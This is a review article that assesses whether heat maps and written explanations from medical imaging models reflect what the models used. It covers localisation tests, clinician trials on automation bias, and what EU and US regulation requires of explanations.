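MedFocus hides whole anatomical regions instead of small squares. The software locates 11 regions, such as the heart and each lung, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known anatomy. It then blacks out a box around each region $c$ in turn, plus four left-right pairs such as both lungs together, and adds up how far the log-probability of each word in the original answer falls:

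$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid \text{original}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{region } c \text{ hidden})\big)$$

MedFocus returns the region with the largest total as the explanation. For a one-word answer whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta_c$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If no region lowers the probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus returns the whole image.

MedFocus outputs an anatomical box, which gives it an advantage on a test that scores boxes. The advantage should be largest on ImaGenome, because the 11 regions come from that collection's own annotations. As expected, MedFocus beats the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and only 1 on VinDr-CXR. It also chose one or both lungs in most cases, and nearly all the marked regions on ImaGenome include lung. A fixed box around both lungs would be a natural control, like the fixed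 box for enlarged hearts, but Xiong and colleagues do not report one.

One test did not use expert boxes. Blacking out the region that MedFocus chose lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out an equally large box on the opposite side of the image lowered it only to 0.57. The chosen regions therefore do affect the answers. The comparison is somewhat circular, since MedFocus picks the region whose removal lowers the answer's probability most, but it rules out the possibility that any black box of that size would have the same effect.

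MedFocus is a reasonable way to find out whether an answer depends on the heart or the lungs, and at 1.65 seconds per X-ray it is faster than occlusion. It is poorly suited to a small nodule because it can't pick out anything smaller than an anatomical region. In one published example about a nodule, every model's explanation covered roughly an entire lung. MedFocus also can't pick out a tag in the corner of the film, because the tag isn't one of its 11 regions.

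### Attention maps against shifted and shuffled controls

Sadanandan and Behzadan audited medical vision-language models using null controls. They measured how much of MedGemma 4B's attention fell inside radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays, then repeated the measurement with control boxes. The radiologists' boxes received 3.7% of the attention, compared with 4.2% for shifted boxes, 5.2% for boxes placed far away and 4.8% for boxes of random size. On average, the model's attention did not concentrate on the disease in these X-rays.

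On a second collection, with 643 detailed outlines, the maps did better than shuffled copies. For one fine-tuned MedGemma, the hottest point of the gradient-weighted attention map fell inside the outline 39.7% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary X-ray classifiers as positive controls, to show that their measures can detect a good map. For one of these classifiers, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time. On this measure, classifiers and vision-language models differ less than the paper's conclusion suggests.

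Comparing attention maps with occlusion maps gives the stronger evidence. If attention showed which patches mattered, the two would have a clearly positive rank correlation.

| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion |
|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | −0.098 |
| MedGemma 4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 |
| MedGemma 4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD 7B | +0.137 |

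LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation with occlusion doesn't count in favor of its heat map, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its occlusion map therefore has almost no signal for a heat map to match. For MedGemma, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout also had negative correlations with occlusion.

On a third collection, the correlations for the three versions of MedGemma were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. Attention and occlusion therefore seem to be nearly unrelated, and the negative correlations do not show that attention generally avoids the evidence. Occlusion is itself an imperfect reference because its grey squares are unfamiliar to the models. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report the same correlation for the two classifiers, which would have shown how closely a good map can agree with occlusion.

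A model can also depend on the right region in one collection of X-rays but not in another. CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, does not expose its attention, so the researchers hid the area a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random box of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the radiologist's box moved the model's margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random box. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. A hospital that runs this check on a public collection should repeat it on its own X-rays.

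### When the model is wrong

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) studies the cases that MedGround-Bench leaves out. The researchers trained two image classifiers, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested them both there and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, and the researchers asked whether heat maps could help identify them.

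They scored each map by its enrichment. This is the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a uniform map scores 1. They also measured how often a correct flag scored higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The table compares Grad-CAM's enrichment with the model's margin, which is how far its score was above the threshold for flagging.

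| Model and site | Enrichment of the map | Model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |
| Vision transformer, training hospital | 0.524 | 0.660 |

The margin was more useful each time. Adding enrichment to an error detector that already used the model's confidence never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site.

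For DenseNet-121, the detector performed worse when moved to Hanoi. At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were associated with correct answers. A rule of thumb that doctors form about heat maps at one hospital could fail at another in the same way.

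Maps of this kind also repeat part of what the score already contains. Some classifiers, including DenseNet-121, average each feature map $A^k$ over all $Z$ positions and then take a weighted sum. Swapping the order of the two sums, and leaving out a constant, gives

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the class activation map, so the model's score is the map's average value. The map's overall brightness therefore shows only how high the score is, and any further information must come from how the brightness is distributed across the image.

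Enrichment is a crude measure of that distribution. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had a map less concentrated on the chest than a uniform one, so the maps for both false alarms and correct flags were generally in a sensible place. A radiologist also looks for finer details, such as whether a map for fluid around the lung highlights the lung's lower edge. The study shows that a simple automatic check of heat maps does not catch errors, but leaves open whether an expert looking at the maps would.

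### Mammograms, CT and MRI

Evidence from other kinds of scan is thinner and mostly concerns whether heat maps highlight the right place. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) reports a radiologist's ratings of 150 heat maps from each of two models that read breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network highlighted the right slice in 37 cases and the core of the lesion in none. Attention maps from a transformer highlighted the right slice in 136 cases and the core in 57. The transformer was also more accurate, so its maps may be better partly because it made better use of the lesion. Maps that reliably find the right slice can still miss the injury within it. On knees, the transformer's maps highlighted the right slice in 47 of 50 cases but the torn cartilage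 in only 3.

The averages can also hide groups of patients for whom the maps are worse. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested three classifiers on 1,345 mammogram views containing cancer. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of other views. Chance does not explain the gap, because a random point would have landed that close slightly more often in dense breasts.

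Much of the gap arose because the two groups had different kinds of cancer. Clusters of tiny calcium specks made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and maps were much worse at finding these specks than at finding solid lumps. After adjustment for such differences, Grad-CAM still missed 7.6 more lesions per 100 in dense breasts, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. The adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, because density influences which cancers doctors detect.

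Jaheen then tested whether the maps or the classifiers were at fault. Filling in the cancer with surrounding tissue lowered the classifiers' scores less in dense breasts. This means the classifiers relied less on the cancer there, so a faithful map should highlight it less. Replacing the trained weights with random ones made the gap disappear, which also suggests that the gap comes from what the classifiers learned. Saporta and colleagues described the same ambiguity, and making progress on it required editing the image.

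Nobody can yet repeat the MedGround-Bench filter on CT or MRI, because Xiong and colleagues found no suitable public editor that changes only a chosen region of such scans. Rare diseases are a harder problem, even for chest X-rays. Saporta and colleagues left out fractures because the test set had fewer than ten. In the audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan, the strongest maps beat shuffled ones on every finding except the two with the fewest cases, which had eight and one. If 5% of answers pass the causal filter, getting 100 usable samples of a finding takes about 2,000 X-rays that show it. If only one X-ray in 2,000 shows the finding, collecting that many means searching about four million.

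## Explanations in clinical decisions and regulation

A heat map improves diagnosis only if it leads clinicians to accept the model's advice more often when the advice is right, or to reject it more often when the advice is wrong. Controlled studies can measure both effects. The heat map's overlap with a radiologist's outline does not show whether either occurs.

### Heat maps from a deliberately biased model

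Regulators had suggested that explanations could protect clinicians from a model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

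Each clinician judged two cases without AI and then six with predictions from image-based models, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

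| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Predictions and heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect may be zero. Even at the top of that range, the maps would have undone less than two thirds of the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations can be counterproductive and quotes the 9.1-point drop with heat maps, but omits the larger drop without them. The trial is evidence that heat maps failed to protect clinicians, but not that they increased the harm.

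Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps showed the biased model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

A faithful map that highlights a hospital tag helps only if someone acts on it, and these clinicians mostly did not. They were fairly young (median age 34), were not radiologists and were answering a web survey. People trained to treat a highlight on an irrelevant part of the image as a warning might do better. But in the dog-breed study with hidden cues, even users who knew that a model might rely on such cues did not clearly reject it because of the heat maps.

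Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). The surgeons read the same 25 brain MRI scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons had already seen each scan twice.

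*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they had already read each image once before they saw its map, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. The study also doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the map from the benefit of knowing the model's answer.

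### Written explanations of chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations from a vision-language model. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, and with both. The model was small and joined an older image classifier to a text generator trained on radiology reports. The researchers chose cases so that its advice was right 70% of the time.

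Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can be correct about the patient without accurately reflecting how the model reached its output.

The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all cases, but when the advice was wrong, readers with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than readers with a heat map alone and 7.3 points less accurate than readers with both. The effect was strongest when a wrong diagnosis came with a largely correct description of the image. Readers were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation.

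Explanations helped when they were accurate for right answers and poor for wrong ones. In those cases, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The overall effect in a hospital would therefore depend on how often its model gives good explanations for wrong answers. Kayser and colleagues deliberately included explanations of every quality, so their average may not apply to another model.

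### Three ways for GPT-4 to present a diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomised trial with 101 US radiologists and GPT-4, an older general-purpose model that accepts images. The radiologists all diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing each answer in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

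| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

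Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists shown the reasoning did much better than those shown the list of diagnoses, but the comparison with a single diagnosis doesn't support that conclusion, since radiologists in both of those groups repeated GPT-4's mistakes about 30% of the time. The reasoning group was 7.2 points more accurate than the single-diagnosis group, and better advice could explain much of that difference. Asking GPT-4 to reason changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, which could add up to 5 points to the radiologists' accuracy.

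The researchers tried to separate the effect of reading the reasoning from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this also removed the cases where the advice differed most. It is still unclear how much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning. The trial also left out very rare diagnoses.

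GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. When a model is more accurate than the doctors it advises, almost anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their average accuracy, including a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

### Accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Overall accuracy mixes two kinds of change. Let $a$ be the share of decisions in which the clinician starts out wrong and the model is right, and $b$ the share in which the clinician starts out right and the model is wrong. If clinicians adopt the right advice at a rate $A$ and resist the wrong advice at a rate $R$, their accuracy changes by about

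$$\Delta \approx aA - b(1-R)$$

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured all four quantities in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 written dermatology questions. After answering, they saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a text-only AI system. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

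In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the system was right. The reverse was true in 48, so $a$ was 23.2% and $b$ was 6.5%. Physicians adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The formula gives a gain of 12.6 percentage points, but the actual gain was 11.8, from 70.8% to 82.6%, because physicians also abandoned six correct answers in other situations.

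The citations affected both rates:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Relying on the citations was generally sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% when they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, which is a small sample. The researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so some wrong answers may have been plausible enough to make both the answer and its sources look convincing.

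A study outside medicine found similar results. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations improved decisions by making people follow the advice more, but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. People also trusted the system more when shown that the photographs and specifications led to the same conclusion, although the study fixed the system's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two agreed. A heat map and a written explanation that agree could similarly look like two independent pieces of evidence, even though both come from one model.

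According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues found in 2024 that radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to AI advice when given local explanations than when given global ones based on typical cases. Being more receptive to the advice helps only when it is correct.

One alternative is to help clinicians check the AI's advice instead of giving them a reason to agree with it. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), some of the 56 clinically trained participants could open a card explaining which part of the X-ray to inspect for fluid around the lung and what to look for. The card had no heat map and wasn't presented as a description of the model's computation. When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card switched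 more often between the AI's advice and the X-ray, and looked at the X-ray for longer. The main results concern where people looked, so they don't establish that the cards made diagnoses more accurate.

### What clinicians prefer

Surveys of doctors are a poor substitute for these trials, because people do not always prefer the explanations that help them. Participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues liked written explanations best, even though these made them most likely to accept wrong advice. They ranked heat maps below no explanation, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

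Surgeons also liked saliency maps less than other displays. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons five displays for software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. On a five-point satisfaction scale, a map of the software's certainty scored highest (4.18) and a saliency map lowest (3.62). Based on these ratings, the researchers call the saliency map the least effective technique. One surgeon objected that it shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident.

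"Least effective" here means least satisfying. The displays were illustrations drawn on one still image, and the study did not measure anyone's decisions. The saliency map scored almost the same as similar training images (3.68), which came last when the surgeons ranked the displays directly.

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* took the opposite view and called heat maps and confidence levels essential. This may be because a radiologist needs to find an abnormality, while a surgeon needs to know how far to trust a boundary next to an artery. One radiologist said that a heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". The localisation and editing tests on chest X-rays give little reason to assume that a heat map shows which parts of the image the model used.

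*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88% of whom considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Across all the explanation methods tested, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses.

### Explanation or validation

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that post-hoc explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients because of what they call the interpretability gap. A heat map shows where the model found evidence but not what the evidence was, so the doctor has to supply the reason and will tend to choose a medically sensible one.

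An explanation is also an approximation that can be wrong, usually at an unknown rate. A doctor who uses it to decide whether to trust a prediction relies on two uncertain outputs instead of one. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown they are safe and effective. They want thorough validation to justify the use of AI in the same way.

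Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, extend the case to step-by-step reasoning. They argue that such text resembles human thought and so encourages people to treat the model as an expert, even when the text is unfaithful. They accept that generating reasoning can make answers more accurate, but want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. The GPT-4 trial fits both parts of their position, because the model's answers improved but radiologists were no better at rejecting the wrong ones than when it gave a single diagnosis.

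Supporters reply that explanations let physicians discover when a model relies on artefacts or on the habits of one institution, and that physicians cannot justify or contest recommendations they do not understand (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*).

The first half of this reply has good support. Heat maps led researchers to the gender bias in a classifier of doctors and nurses and to the source tag on horse pictures. In both cases, the researchers were examining the model without time pressure and confirmed their suspicions in other ways. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept explanations for examining models in this way, so the dispute is about showing a single explanation to a doctor deciding about a single patient.

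People can fairly demand to contest a model's decisions, but an unfaithful explanation can lead them to challenge the wrong thing. A doctor might show that a highlighted shadow is harmless when the model's output depended on something else. If a model misses a tumour in a woman with dense breasts, knowing how often it misses such tumours would give her a stronger case than a heat map of her own mammogram.

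A drug trial shows how well a treatment works for patients like those who took part. Validation is limited in the same way, so a test set with three cases of a disease provides almost no evidence about how well a model handles that disease. Explanations are most attractive for patients with such diseases, because they seem to offer evidence about the individual case. But a heat map for a rare disease looks as sharp as any other, whereas a validation result based on three cases has a wide confidence interval that shows how uncertain it is. This is a good reason to give validation more weight than explanations, even when the test set has few relevant cases.

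### What a hospital would have to measure

Published studies cannot settle the matter for a particular hospital. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies and found only one that evaluated explanations with clinicians. Many of the high accuracies came from testing on the same data source that the researchers had used for training. A hospital could run its own comparison as follows:

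1. Clinicians read each X-ray and record an answer before they see any advice.
2. They then see either the model's answer alone or the answer with an explanation, assigned at random.
3. They record a final answer, and the hospital compares both answers with a reliable diagnosis.
4. The hospital calculates the adoption of right advice and the resistance to wrong advice separately, for each important finding and patient group.
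5. Independently of the clinicians, it edits or hides the highlighted regions to check whether the model's answer depends on them.

Collecting enough wrong advice is difficult. Suppose clinicians resist wrong advice 65% of the time and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 75%. Each group needs about 330 decisions in which the clinician starts out right and the model is wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 6.5% of decisions met this condition. At that rate, the hospital would need about 5,000 decisions per group, and more if each clinician's answers resemble one another. It can reduce this number by adding cases that the model gets wrong, but frequent errors could teach participants to distrust the AI by default. Han and colleagues limited wrong advice to a quarter of their cases for this reason.

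An average gain can also hide a loss on rare conditions. If the model corrected clinicians' potential errors in 5% of cases of some rare disease but contradicted their right answers in 20%, the formula, with the adoption and resistance rates from the dermatology study, would give $0.05 \times 0.643 - 0.20 \times 0.354$, a fall in accuracy of about 4 points. The hospital's overall figures would not show this fall, and a few cases without errors would be weak evidence against it, as with samples of explanations.

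Differences between patient groups need the same attention. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model matched or outperformed radiologists on three chest X-ray findings, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938, but that how often it missed disease varied substantially more between demographic groups than it did for radiologists. Fahad and colleagues cite a system for outlining skin lesions that scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin for overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

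A model's performance can also differ by diagnosis. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model that used patient records, not images, to predict deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. Its AUC was 0.87 for infectious diseases and 0.77 for cancers and other tumours.

The test cases should also resemble the hospital's daily work. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that vision-language models did much worse on real consultations than on public benchmarks. Notes from the referring clinician improved their accuracy, but the models often relied too heavily on incomplete or misleading notes, a problem that a trial with only clean images would miss.

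### What EU and US rules require

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Software that helps diagnose disease from X-rays normally does. Two articles matter most for explanations:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", which leaves room for systems without such features.
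- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and medical devices are high-risk under a different provision. A patient therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation merely because a doctor used an AI medical device to read an X-ray. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. In those cases, the hospital or authority has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it could do so without describing the model's internal computation.

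These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to another part of the Act's annexes, which would largely remove them from the direct scope of Articles 13 and 14.

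In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The conditions include that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and that it does not analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, that software must meet all the conditions. A model that analyses X-rays is therefore still a device, even if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

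The review condition matters more for text-based systems like CORA. It rests on the idea that professionals who can examine the basis for a recommendation will not depend on it too heavily. But some of the physicians who had that opportunity gave up right answers because a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI that does count as a device. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its limitations, report its performance for relevant patient groups and plan how to monitor it after release. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued principles that list a device's logic among the information to communicate, but only when it is available. Such guidance is not legally binding.

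None of these EU or US texts requires heat maps, and none sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful. They call for accuracy figures, results by patient group and human oversight, which are closer to the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues want. A manufacturer can still add a heat map, and a hospital that buys the product should ask for evidence that the map reflects what the model used.
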